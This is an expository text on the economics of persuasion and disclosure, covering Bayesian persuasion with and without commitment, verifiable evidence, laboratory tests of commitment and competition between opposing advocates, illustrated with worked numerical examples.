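In models of Bayesian persuasion, a sender chooses a test before he knows its result, whereas in cheap talk he sees the facts first and then chooses his words. The law may require a prosecutor to report whatever a forensic test finds, for example, but he can still influence the verdict through his choice of test. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how much he can gain this way when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

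### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and convict 30 per cent if the investigation always uncovered the truth.

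The prosecutor can double that figure. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor reports honestly and the judge interprets the evidence correctly, yet the investigation does not make her right more often.

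No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions, because only 30 defendants are guilty and the judge will convict a group only if at least half of its members are guilty. In general, if the prior is μ and she convicts at a probability of q or more, the highest possible conviction rate is μ/q when μ is below q. A judge who insisted on 0.9 would convict at most a third of defendants, and the prosecutor's best investigation would flag only one in 21 innocent defendants. She would not benefit from the investigation either. A standard of 0.9 means that she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the harm from 3.3 wrongful convictions per 100 defendants exactly cancels out the benefit of the 30 correct ones.

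When the judge in the main example acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, and when she convicts, she is barely persuaded of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that optimal tests have these two properties under quite general conditions. If the investigation cleared some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could flag them too, which would add convictions and make a flag more convincing. If a flag were more convincing than it had to be, he could flag a few more innocent people and still win convictions.

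### Finding the best test on a graph

Whatever test the sender chooses, the receiver's posteriors must average to her prior. In the example, the judge's posterior is 0 in 40 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the other 60 per cent, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint, so every set of posteriors with the right average has a test that produces it, and Bayes' rule shows which one. Here the investigation must flag 60 per cent of defendants, half of them innocent. Flagged innocent people are therefore 30 per cent of all defendants. Since 70 per cent of defendants are innocent, the test must flag 3/7 of the innocent.

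The prosecutor can therefore choose the posteriors first and work out the test afterwards. The prosecutor can find the best posteriors by plotting the payoff from the judge's decision against the judge's probability of guilt. The payoff is 0 for probabilities below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the graph is a single step. A test with two possible results gives two points on the graph, one for each posterior. The prosecutor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those points.

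The highest such line follows the path of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. It rises from the bottom left corner to the edge of the step, where the probability is 0.5 and the payoff is 1, and then runs flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The ends of the sloping part, at probabilities 0 and 0.5, are the posteriors that the best test produces. This method is called concavification, and Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used it earlier to study repeated games. It also gives the figure of 1.67 for the fund adviser with commitment.

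The shape of the graph determines how much the sender should reveal. If it curves upwards like a bowl, the string touches it only at the two ends, and he does best by disclosing everything. If it is shaped like a dome, the string lies along the graph everywhere, and he should disclose nothing. If it is a straight line, he does equally well whatever he discloses. The seller in the running example has a straight-line graph, because his average price is 0.5 under any test. If his satisfaction were the square root of the price, he would prefer no test, which would give him an average of 0.71, to a fully revealing one, which would give him 0.67. If it were the square of the price, he would prefer to reveal everything, because he would average 0.33 with a fully revealing test and 0.25 with none.

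Partial disclosure is often best when the receiver has only a few options, because the graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief then has steps. The judge was going to acquit anyway, so evidence of innocence does the prosecutor no harm, while strong enough evidence of guilt gets him a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the receiver has a finite number of options, the sender almost always gains from some test, provided there is any news he would want her to hear.

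Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that closer interests can lead to less communication, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model. A judge willing to convict at a 0.3 probability of guilt would be closer to the prosecutor's view, and the prosecutor would show her nothing.

### Who sets the pass mark

Suppose the buyer in the running example no longer names a price. The item costs 0.6, and she buys it if she expects its quality to be at least 0.6. The seller earns the same amount from every sale. Without any information, she expects a quality of 0.5 and buys nothing. If she knew the quality of every item, she would buy the best 40 per cent.

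The seller can do better with a pass-or-fail laboratory test. If the pass mark is m, the items that pass have an average quality of (1 + m)/2. A pass mark of 0.2 makes this average 0.6, which is just high enough to persuade the buyer, and the seller sells the 80 per cent of his items that pass. With a pass mark of 0.1, the average would be only 0.55 and he would sell nothing.

| Pass mark | Items sold | Average quality of items sold | Sold items that are worth less than the price | Buyer's average gain per item offered |
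|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.6 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.7 | 33% | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.8 | 0% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.9 | 0% | 0.06 |

If the buyer sets the pass mark, she will choose 0.6, which is worth as much to her as knowing the exact quality of every item. If the seller sets it, the buyer gains nothing, even though the laboratory is equally honest in both cases. An accurate certificate may therefore be useless to the people who rely on it if the party seeking their approval chose the standard. A buyer who insists on an average quality of 0.7 will get a stricter pass mark, 0.4, but if the price is also 0.7, she again gains nothing. She might do better if other people could run their own tests, as the discussion of competing advocates will show.

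A graph of the seller's payoff against expected quality is less reliable here than in the judge's case. The string method gives a sales rate of 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent, but the true maximum is 80 per cent. To reach 83 per cent, every item that failed would have to be worth exactly 0, and too few items are that bad. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that such a graph reveals whether a sender can gain from a test but may overstate the gain.

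With more than two options, the best test may not be a single cut-off. Titova and Zhang discuss an example in which the sender earns 0, 1 or 3, depending on whether the receiver expects a quality below 1/3, between 1/3 and 2/3, or above 2/3. The best single cut-off gives the top grade to everything above 1/3, and the sender earns 2 on average. He can earn 2.08 by giving the top grade to items above 0.44 and to a few poor ones between 0.17 and 0.23, and the middle grade to the items between these two groups.

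### The objection that senders cannot commit

The prosecutor's plan works only if he cannot change the result. If he could rewrite the laboratory's reports, he would write "guilty" in every one, and the judge would acquit everyone. If he knew the truth and could hide evidence but not fake it, he would prove guilt in the 30 per cent of cases where the defendant is guilty, and she would take his silence as a sign of innocence. His conviction rate is 60 per cent with commitment, 30 per cent with verifiable evidence alone and zero with cheap talk.

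Little (2023) argues in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that political scientists and economists have adopted the commitment model too readily. Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper has overtaken Crawford and Sobel's in citations, but a search for "Bayesian persuasion" returns almost only theoretical papers. Little considers the insights from these models mainly technical and the models poorly suited to most research on campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. A politician giving a speech, for example, has not committed to any rule about what he will say.

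Kamenica and Gentzkow's defence starts with cases where something outside the sender's control binds him. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors will volunteer the rest. Clinical trial registration binds medical researchers similarly. Schools choose a grading policy before they see students' work, and university departments follow fixed rules about what information to collect for tenure reviews. Sometimes the receiver watches the test herself, as when she tries a limited version of a program.

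The assumption is also weaker than it looks. The prosecutor does not have to promise to stop investigating, because he has no reason to continue. A flag already secures a conviction, and without one the defendant is certainly innocent. He does not have to promise to report the result either, provided he cannot fake it and the judge knows which test he ran. If he said nothing, she would infer an unfavourable result.

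Kamenica and Gentzkow add that no form of communication can give the sender more than he gets with commitment, so their model sets an upper limit even where he cannot commit. He may achieve far less than that limit, however. In the judge example, the prosecutor wins convictions in 60 per cent of cases with commitment and in none with cheap talk.

### Reputation and partial credibility

A sender who deals with receivers repeatedly may keep to his rule to protect his reputation. Suppose the seller certifies his own items and promises to pass only those with a quality above 0.2. If a buyer later finds that an item he certified has a quality of 0.1, she knows he broke his promise. One false certificate gains him one sale. But if buyers then stop believing him, he loses eight sales for every ten items he offers afterwards, so cheating is profitable only if he expects to leave the market soon.

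The prosecutor's promise is harder to check. Half of the people he flags are innocent even when he keeps to his plan, so a single wrongful conviction doesn't show that he broke it. The judge would have to compare the share of defendants he flags over many cases with the 60 per cent that the plan implies. Reputation therefore works better for clear cut-offs than for rules that involve chance, and it works only if receivers eventually learn the truth.

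*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies senders who can only partly commit. The sender announces a way of testing and reporting, but with some probability she can replace the result with a message of her choice. The receiver cannot tell whether she has done so. Her credibility is the probability that the official report goes out unaltered.

In the judge's case, the prosecutor can lose a lot of credibility before the conviction rate falls. The judge will accept false flags for up to 3/7 of innocent defendants, whether they come from the official test or from interference. If the prosecutor can interfere in a fifth of cases, he commissions a more accurate test to compensate, and the conviction rate stays at 60 per cent. Once he can interfere in more than 3/7 of cases, even a perfect official test cannot make a flag convincing, and the conviction rate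 drops from 60 per cent to zero.

Lower credibility can also benefit the receiver. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if it puts the chance of a good economy at 3/4 or more. It invests nothing if the chance is below 1/4, and otherwise makes a small investment, worth 1. If the central bank is fully independent, the leader asks it for a report that is right three times out of four. The firm then makes the large investment after good news and the small one after bad news, which gives the leader an average of 1.5. The firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as without any report.

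Now suppose the leader can dictate the message a third of the time. If the bank issued the same report, good news would mean only a 5/8 chance of a good economy, and the firm would never make a large investment. The leader does best by asking for a report that is always accurate unless she interferes. Good news then means exactly a 3/4 chance of a good economy. The firm invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad, so the average investment is 1.33, and its expected profit rises to 0.33. If the leader could interfere slightly more often, no report could persuade the firm to make a large investment, and it would make a small one whatever the bank reported.

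Lipnowski and colleagues show that wherever a sender can benefit from persuasion, her payoff collapses in this way at some level of credibility for some prior. This rarely happens when her credibility is almost complete. The commitment model is therefore usually a good approximation for senders who are almost always bound by their rules, but it can be badly wrong for senders bound only most of the time. Whether AI models in use are bound in this sense is a question for the discussion of AI advisers.

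### Vague but true statements instead of commitment

The seller with a fixed price does not need a laboratory or a promise if he can prove true statements about his item. If every seller whose item has a quality of 0.2 or more proves only that it is "at least 0.2", the buyer expects an average of 0.6 and buys. Then 80 per cent of items sell, as many as with commitment.

This group does not unravel, because the price is fixed and a seller of quality 0.9 already makes his sale. A seller of quality 0.1 would like to join the group, but he cannot prove the statement because it is false for him. Titova and Zhang proved that when the receiver has two options and the state can take any value in a continuous range, there is always an equilibrium that gives the sender as much as he could get with commitment.

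The method fails for the prosecutor because he has only two kinds of case. To win convictions in 60 per cent of cases, he would have to make a persuasive statement about 3/7 of innocent defendants and one that damages his case about the rest. But if he can make the persuasive statement about every innocent defendant, he will. Titova and Zhang show that this problem fades as the number of possible kinds of case grows and each becomes unlikely. He can then use a cut-off between stronger and weaker cases instead of choosing at random.

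Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, reached a similar conclusion for senders who never gain by revealing everything. In one of their cases, a customer can prove how much she values a product before a monopolist sets the price. If she proved her exact value, he would charge that amount. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and production is free. Without disclosure, he charges 0.5 and customers gain 0.125 on average. If customers with values below 0.5 prove only that, he charges them 0.25. Customers with higher values still pay 0.5, and the average gain rises to 0.156. Ali and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, voluntary disclosure can come as close as one likes to any outcome that commitment could produce. Their other applications include insurance and bargaining over policy.

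Such results show what can happen, but other equilibria exist. In the seller's case, the buyer could take "at least 0.2" to mean exactly 0.2 and refuse to buy. Sellers above 0.6 would then prove that they are above 0.6, and the buyer would gain 0.08 per item instead of nothing. She loses nothing by refusing even if all sellers above 0.2 make the vague statement, because their items are worth no more on average than the price. In the insurance case, some equilibria leave applicants worse off than if they could not disclose anything.

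This weakens Grossman's case against compulsory disclosure. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that voluntary disclosure may not lead to full revelation even when it allows it, and that a disclosure requirement can still help the receiver substantially by ruling out the vague statements senders prefer.

### Secret tests and private knowledge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver knows which test the sender chose. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who investigates in secret and faces limits on how far he can misreport what he finds. If he can prove news that is good enough to improve his position, the receiver ends up knowing everything he knows. He still influences her, but only by choosing what not to find out. For example, the prosecutor could secretly run his usual investigation and prove to the judge that the chance of guilt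 is 0.5, and he would not want to learn more.

This works only if he can prove what all his evidence together implies. A seller who shows one passed test but may have run ten has not done that. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) likewise notes that a sender who tests in private can depart from his plan both in what he looks for and in what he then reveals.

Escudé found that making claims more verifiable helps such a sender in much the same way as more commitment does. The receiver does best under a stricter rule that lets the sender prove the good state conclusively but prove nothing weaker. If the judge could verify only certain guilt, the prosecutor would have to investigate fully, and the judge would convict only the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty.

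The sender may also know something before choosing a test. Shaofei Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, gives the example of an entrepreneur who builds a prototype to impress an investor. If she is confident in her technology, she may build a more complete prototype, so her choice of test is itself evidence. When good results are not too expensive relative to bad ones, the investor learns more than he would from an entrepreneur with no private knowledge. But if each success is costly, perhaps because she pays her engineers a bonus for every working feature, confident and doubtful entrepreneurs may choose the same limited test, and the investor may learn less.

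### Testing commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested the effects of commitment and verifiability in an experiment with 384 students at New York University, using the urn with two blue balls and one red. Receivers earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and senders earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Each sender set a public reporting plan, which was binding with probability ρ; otherwise the sender could revise it privately. Senders could lie about the colour in half of the sessions, and in the rest they could hide it but not lie.

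With full commitment, a sender who can lie should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A sender who can only hide the colour can achieve the same result by staying silent about those balls and saying "blue" for the rest. He hides the red balls, which are good news for him, so that his silence persuades the receiver to guess red. Either way, an ideal receiver would guess red two times out of three.

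The table shows how informative senders were in the last 10 of 25 rounds, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess an ideal receiver would make.

| Probability that the plan is binding (ρ) | Sender can lie: predicted | Observed | Sender can only hide: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

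As the theory predicts, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who could only hide information less informative. Senders also revised their plans as expected. When ρ was 0.8 and they could lie, the correlation was 0.43 for their public plans but 0.02 for their private revisions. Receivers understood this and gave much less weight to the announced plan when it was unlikely to be binding.

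The theory predicted the size of these effects less well. With full commitment the two rules should give the same result, but senders who could only hide the colour were more than twice as informative as those who could lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call commitment blindness. When ρ was 0.8, senders chose the public plan that would suit a sender with no commitment at all in about 30 per cent of cases where they could lie and 33 per cent where they could not. Those who could lie planned to say "red" every time, which should convince nobody, while those who could only hide the colour planned to reveal every red ball, which made the colour of every ball clear. A dislike of lying would not explain the gap, because it would make senders who could lie more informative than predicted, and they were less informative.

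Receivers were far from ideal. *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) describes a simpler version with full commitment and only two messages. When the plan and message together made red at least as likely as blue, receivers guessed red only 57 per cent of the time. They also reacted to the word itself, guessing red in these cases 62 per cent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 per cent if it was "blue". Some receivers demanded too much evidence and others too little.

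A sender facing these receivers should reveal more than the theory recommends, because a message that is only just convincing often fails. Fréchette and colleagues calculated that the most profitable correlation was about 0.60 for senders who could lie and 0.75 for those who could not. Senders who could not lie came close to 0.75. Given the 0.60 figure, it is even harder to explain as good strategy why senders who could lie revealed so little.

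The supplement also reports a version in which receivers needed a probability of 3/4 before guessing red was worthwhile. Senders revealed more, as the theory predicts. The difference between an ideal receiver's average posterior when the ball was red and when it was blue rose from 0.30 to 0.42, compared with a predicted rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Stricter receivers therefore got better evidence, but the improvement was smaller than it would have been if senders had fully used their commitment.

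In theory, banning lies makes no difference when the sender is fully committed to a public plan. In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, however, the correlation between the ball's colour and real receivers' guesses was 0.68 when senders could not lie and 0.22 when they could. In the published version of the study, they suggest that this gap gives verifiable information a new role in practice.

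## Competing advocates: when opposing interests bring out the facts

The prosecutor who chose his own forensic test had no opponent. In most trials a defence lawyer answers the prosecutor, and legislators also tend to hear from more than one side. Many people believe that competition between opposing sides brings out the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, trace the protection of free speech, limits on media ownership and the adversarial court system to this belief. Economic models support the belief under some conditions and contradict it under others.

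### Ten facts and a naive judge

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a company may build a dam. Ten facts matter equally, six for the dam and four against it. The builder's lawyer and a lawyer for the local farmers both know all ten. Each can prove any fact or withhold it, but neither can invent one. The judge naively counts the facts she hears, without wondering what the lawyers left out.

If she hears only the farmers' lawyer, she counts four facts against the dam and none for it, and wrongly forbids it. If she hears only the builder's lawyer, she counts six facts for the dam and none against, and allows it. That decision is right only by luck, because he would have hidden the unfavourable facts even if there had been eight of them. When both lawyers speak, the builder's lawyer proves the six favourable facts and his opponent proves the other four. She then knows all ten facts, although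 neither lawyer told her anything that hurt his own client.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) centres on this case. A sophisticated judge might not need the second lawyer. If she knew that there were ten facts and that the builder's lawyer had all of them, she would treat the four he left out as unfavourable, by the unraveling argument. But if she thought there were only eight, she would overlook two of the omitted facts. When the advocates have opposing interests, she needs less suspicion and less prior knowledge of the subject.

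The argument requires that, as Gentzkow and Kamenica state it, in every state of the world some sender wants that state to be known. For a naive judge, this means that whenever missing facts would lead her to a wrong decision, someone who can prove those facts must prefer the right decision. That person would speak up, so the wrong decision cannot last. The two lawyers meet this condition, since wrongly allowing the dam hurts the farmers and wrongly forbidding it hurts the builder. The condition guarantees the right decision, but not that every fact comes out. Once four facts against the dam are out, the builder's lawyer needs to reveal only five of his six facts to win.

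Suppose a cement supplier's lawyer replaces the farmers' lawyer, and only three facts favour the dam while seven count against it. Both lawyers prove the same three facts, and the judge allows a dam that she should forbid. Adding a hundred more suppliers would make no difference, because none of them gains by correcting her. Cheap talk can fail in a similar way. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that when experts speak in turn, consulting two who are biased in the same direction is never worthwhile.

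Even rivals can share an interest in hiding a fact. Suppose one company wants to build the dam at a northern site and another at a southern site, but the river is too dry for any dam. Each company will expose the faults of the other's site, but neither will mention the dry river, since that would defeat its own proposal too. The naive judge then learns which site is better and approves a dam there, even though neither site should have one.

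### Facts that only one side has

The two lawyers were also useful because they both knew all the facts. Suppose four facts favour the dam and six count against it, but the farmers' lawyer has found only three of the six. The builder's lawyer knows the other three and says nothing, so the judge counts four to three and wrongly allows the dam. To avoid this mistake, the judge has to ask which side would have had proof if it existed.

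Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared two ways to settle a dispute. In the adversarial procedure, an arbitrator hears evidence from two opposed parties, who may or may not have any. In the inquisitorial procedure, he investigates for himself. Shin assumed that the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties, and found that the adversarial procedure was still strictly better.

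An invented example shows how this can happen. A customer says that a contractor did faulty work, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Whichever it is, the customer has an 80 per cent chance of obtaining proof, and the contractor has a 40 per cent chance. An arbitrator who investigated the claim himself would have a 60 per cent chance, the average of the two. He would have to guess in the other 40 per cent of cases, and half of those guesses would be wrong, so he would decide 20 per cent of all disputes wrongly.

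If he listens to the parties instead, each shows proof only when it helps their own case. A customer with a true claim lacks proof 20 per cent of the time, while a contractor facing a false claim lacks proof 60 per cent of the time, so when neither shows proof, the claim is three times as likely to be false as true. The arbitrator should therefore rule against the customer unless she proves her case. He is then wrong only when the claim is true and she has no proof, which happens in 10 per cent of disputes.

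In general, if the parties' chances of having proof are c and r, the error rates in this example are

adversarial: (1 − the larger of c and r)/2

inquisitorial: (1 − the average of c and r)/2

The arbitrator gains by placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party, because he can infer more from that party's silence. In an earlier draft, Shin (1996) describes the advantage as one of increasing returns to a party's information. In the example, raising the customer's chance of proof from zero to 40 per cent would prevent no mistakes, but any further increase would prevent some. The example is simpler than Shin's model, and in it the two procedures perform equally well when both parties are equally informed.

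Many courts and agencies use the inquisitorial procedure, which would be odd if the adversarial one always did better. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) raises this puzzle and finds that, in its model, some combinations of parameters always favour the inquisitorial procedure. Shin's assumption about what the arbitrator knows also matters a good deal. In the example, an investigator who found proof more than 80 per cent of the time would do better than the two parties.

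Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also found that neither system is always better when evidence is costly. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. Their relative accuracy can depend on how the errors in the evidence are distributed. For example, the midpoint of the highest and lowest of ten measurements is a better estimate than the average of all ten if the errors are spread evenly between two limits, but a worse one if they follow a bell curve.

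### Paying people to look

So far, we have assumed that each party either has evidence or lacks it, but somebody usually has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that partisans are cheaper to motivate to do this than a neutral investigator. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy*, an employer may be unable to write an enforceable contract about the quality of evidence, but anyone can see what she decided, so she pays her investigators according to the decision.

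Suppose a minister can expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expansion and, independently, evidence for cuts. A search for either kind costs an investigator $21,000 in effort and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The minister acts on the evidence if she receives only one kind, and leaves the programme alone if she receives both or neither.

She could hire one investigator and pay him a reward whenever she changes the programme. If he searches on one side, he has a 30 per cent chance of being paid. If he searches on both, she changes the programme only when exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. The second search raises his chance of being paid by only 12 percentage points, because a second finding can cancel the first. To cover the $21,000 cost of that search, she must offer a reward of $175,000. On average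 she pays $73,500 for work that costs him $42,000.

Alternatively, the minister could hire one advocate for expansion and another for cuts, and pay each only if the decision favours that advocate's side. An advocate who searches wins when she finds something and her opponent does not, which happens 21 per cent of the time. A reward of $100,000 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the minister pays the two advocates a combined $42,000 on average.

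The single investigator becomes harder to motivate as evidence becomes easier to find. If x is the chance that a search succeeds, his second search changes his chance of payment by x(1 − 2x), which is zero when x is 0.5 and negative above that. When x is 0.5 or more, no payment based on the decision can make him search on both sides. Rewarding him for leaving the programme alone does not help, because he could earn that reward without searching.

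Beniers and colleagues add that advocates may work better in turn than at the same time. Governments often let spending ministries make their case first and the finance ministry look for cuts afterwards. If both advocates have several months to search and one succeeds early, the other has little chance of winning outright and may give up. The minister can keep the other advocate searching by also paying her when the programme stays as it is, but then advocates sometimes collect money for doing nothing. If the advocates search in turn, the minister in the example could offer the later one $70,000 for whichever decision her evidence would bring about. However, searching in turn either delays the decision or leaves less time for each search.

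*Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that base pay on the evidence itself and finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones. *Brave New Data* (2026) reaches a related result for a buyer who hires one expert to look for proof of either of two states. The best contract rewards both kinds of proof equally when proof costs little to acquire, but only one kind when it costs a lot, even though the two states are otherwise alike. Rewarding only one kind leads to somewhat worse decisions but lets the buyer pay the expert less.

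These savings come with a drawback if advocates can suppress what they find. Beniers and colleagues assume that they cannot, and that they find only what they are looking for. In reality, a company that tests a drug for benefits may discover a side effect. Its advocate will keep quiet, so the public has to rely on the other side to find it independently. If the opponent has a 60 per cent chance of finding a side effect that the company already knows about, it stays hidden in the other 40 per cent of cases.

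A neutral investigator whose pay depends on the decision has the same temptation. In 9 per cent of cases the minister's single investigator finds evidence on both sides, and he is paid only if he hides one of the findings. Two advocates would have reported both. To avoid this problem without using advocates, the minister needs an investigator whose pay does not depend on the decision, and has to find some other way to make him work hard.

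The decision-maker may also have motives of her own. Palumbo argues in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition* that a decision-maker with wide discretion should get her information from the parties to the dispute. Their opposing interests check abusive decisions, although the parties will also manipulate the information.

### Separate evidence and the cost of speaking

Two opposed advocates often have different evidence, for instance because each has commissioned a study. Kartik and colleagues asked how a second sender changes what the first one discloses. As in Dye's model, each sender may or may not have evidence and cannot prove that he has none. The senders' findings are independent given the truth, so one study helps predict what the other found only by providing evidence about the truth.

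Suppose a manufacturer wants a regulator to think that his product is safe. If he shows his evidence, she adopts the estimate it implies. If he says nothing, she puts the probability that the product is safe at 0.4. At his disclosure threshold, he does equally well either way. Now suppose a rival will also speak, with evidence as good as a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. Whether the manufacturer then discloses more or less depends on where he expects the regulator's estimate to end up if he stays silent.

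If messages are free, his evidence at the threshold must also imply an estimate of 0.4, so he and the regulator agree. Nobody expects new evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction, so he expects the regulator's estimate to average 0.4 even with the rival involved. Silence is therefore worth as much to him as before, and his threshold does not change.

Now suppose that hiding evidence costs him 0.1, perhaps as an expected fine. At the old threshold, disclosing his evidence earns him 0.3, the same as silence after the fine (0.4 − 0.1). But his evidence, which the regulator has not seen, makes him less confident than she is that the product is safe, so he expects the rival's evidence to lower her estimate. With the 80 per cent test, her estimate would move to 0.73 after a good result and 0.14 after a bad one. He gives a good result a probability of 0.38, so he expects her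 estimate to average 0.365. After the fine, silence is worth 0.265, less than the 0.3 he gets from disclosing, so he discloses.

If disclosing costs 0.1 instead, the evidence at the old threshold implies 0.5, because it must beat silence by the amount of the cost. He now thinks that silence leaves the regulator too pessimistic, and he expects the rival's evidence to raise her estimate to 0.435 on average. Disclosure still earns him only 0.4 after the cost, so he stays silent and relies on the rival's evidence to correct part of her pessimism.

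| Cost to the manufacturer | What his evidence implies | Regulator's estimate after his silence | Where he expects her to end up once the rival speaks | Effect of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No change |
| 0.1 for hiding | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.365 | He discloses more |
| 0.1 for disclosing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.435 | He discloses less |

The calculation depends on how informative the rival's message is, not on whether she wants the regulator to approve the product or ban it. The underlying theorem comes from Kartik, Lee and Suen's *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019). If two people disagree about which of two states is true but agree on how to interpret the coming evidence, each expects it to bring the other's estimate closer to his own on average. More informative evidence strengthens this effect.

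When hiding evidence is costly, each sender discloses more if the other is more open, and the listener always gains from a second sender. When disclosing is costly, a second sender still adds evidence, but the first sender responds by disclosing less, so the listener may be worse off overall.

Kartik and colleagues give an example of this with two opposed senders. The two states are equally likely, and each sender has an 80 per cent chance of being informed. An informed sender has conclusive proof 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise he has weak evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. Disclosure costs a sender 0.36, which is very high, since he gains only 0.5 from moving the listener from complete ignorance to certainty.

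A lone sender shows the listener any evidence that favours him, whether conclusive or weak. Showing weak evidence earns him 0.70 − 0.36, or 0.34, while silence would earn him 0.31. With an opponent, silence earns him 0.46 on average, so he withholds his weak evidence, and his opponent does the same. The listener now receives conclusive evidence in both directions but no weak evidence, and her average squared error rises from 0.186 to 0.190. Adding the second sender therefore leaves her slightly worse off, even though the two senders want opposite things.

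If the cost rises to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one sender never discloses and the other again discloses his weak evidence, so the listener does as well as she did with one sender. A policy that slightly lowers everyone's disclosure cost can likewise leave her worse informed.

This changes if the senders may hold the same piece of evidence. Kartik and colleagues show that opposed senders then each disclose less than they would alone, even when messages are free. In the running example, a lone seller who knows his quality with probability 0.75 discloses it if it is above 0.33. Suppose a critic who wants the price to be low also learns the quality with probability 0.75. If neither speaks, the critic may be hiding good news, so the buyer is less suspicious of the seller's silence and pays 0.5. The seller therefore discloses only quality above 0.5, and the critic discloses only quality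 below it.

The buyer still benefits here because the critic reveals the poor items that the seller hides. Her average squared error falls from 0.037 to 0.021. But if the critic were informed less often than the seller, the buyer would learn about items just above 0.33 less often than she did with the seller alone. This problem does not arise in Milgrom and Roberts's case, since both lawyers are certain to know all the facts.

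### Rival tests

When senders choose tests in advance and everyone sees the results, nobody can hide anything, but competition may still reduce what the public learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two companies, each selling a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the rest buy it only if it has a more than 50 per cent chance of working well for them. Each company can run a test that shows which patients its drug suits, or run no test.

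| | Company 2 runs no test | Company 2 tests its drug |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 runs no test | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 tests its drug | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

The figures are the shares of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2. If both companies test, they sell to 68 per cent of patients together instead of 50, because the cautious patients begin to buy. But a company that tests alone loses the 80 per cent of patients for whom its drug turns out not to work well. Each company sells more by not testing, whatever the other does, so neither tests and patients learn nothing. A single company that owned both drugs would test both.

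The result changes if each company may also test the other's drug. A company gains by exposing its rival's failures, and full information about both drugs becomes an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica turned this contrast into a general condition, which they call Blackwell-connectedness after the statistician David Blackwell. The condition holds if each sender, whatever tests the others run, can add one that raises the total information to any more informative outcome the group could have produced. In that case, no equilibrium is less informative than what the senders would choose if they colluded to maximise their total payoff. If the condition fails, collusion would inform the public better under some preferences.

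The proof in one direction is short. If collusion would produce more information than competition, at least one sender must prefer the collusive outcome. If she can supply the missing information alone, she will, so the competitive outcome was not an equilibrium. Competition and collusion may also produce different kinds of information that cannot be ranked, so the result does not show that competition always produces more. A particular listener might find the collusive kind more useful.

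The condition is hard to meet. In another of their examples, one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and wants the public to have good evidence about their safety, while its competitor prefers doubt. If each can afford only a limited amount of research, the first company does all it can and the second does none. If they acted jointly, they would do twice as much. The first company would like to pay the second to do research, but such a deal may not be enforceable.

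Competition reveals the most when both sides can run the same tests, meet the condition and have exactly opposed interests. The prosecutor's best test flagged 60 defendants in 100, half of them innocent. A defence lawyer with access to the same laboratory would order a second test for those 60 and clear the innocent half. If the defence tried to leave some guilty defendants in doubt, the prosecutor would test them. The only stable outcome is full information, which raises the judge's correct verdicts from 70 in 100 to all 100. Similarly, a rival who could retest the items that the seller passed at 0.2 would raise the buyer's average gain from zero to 0.08 per item.

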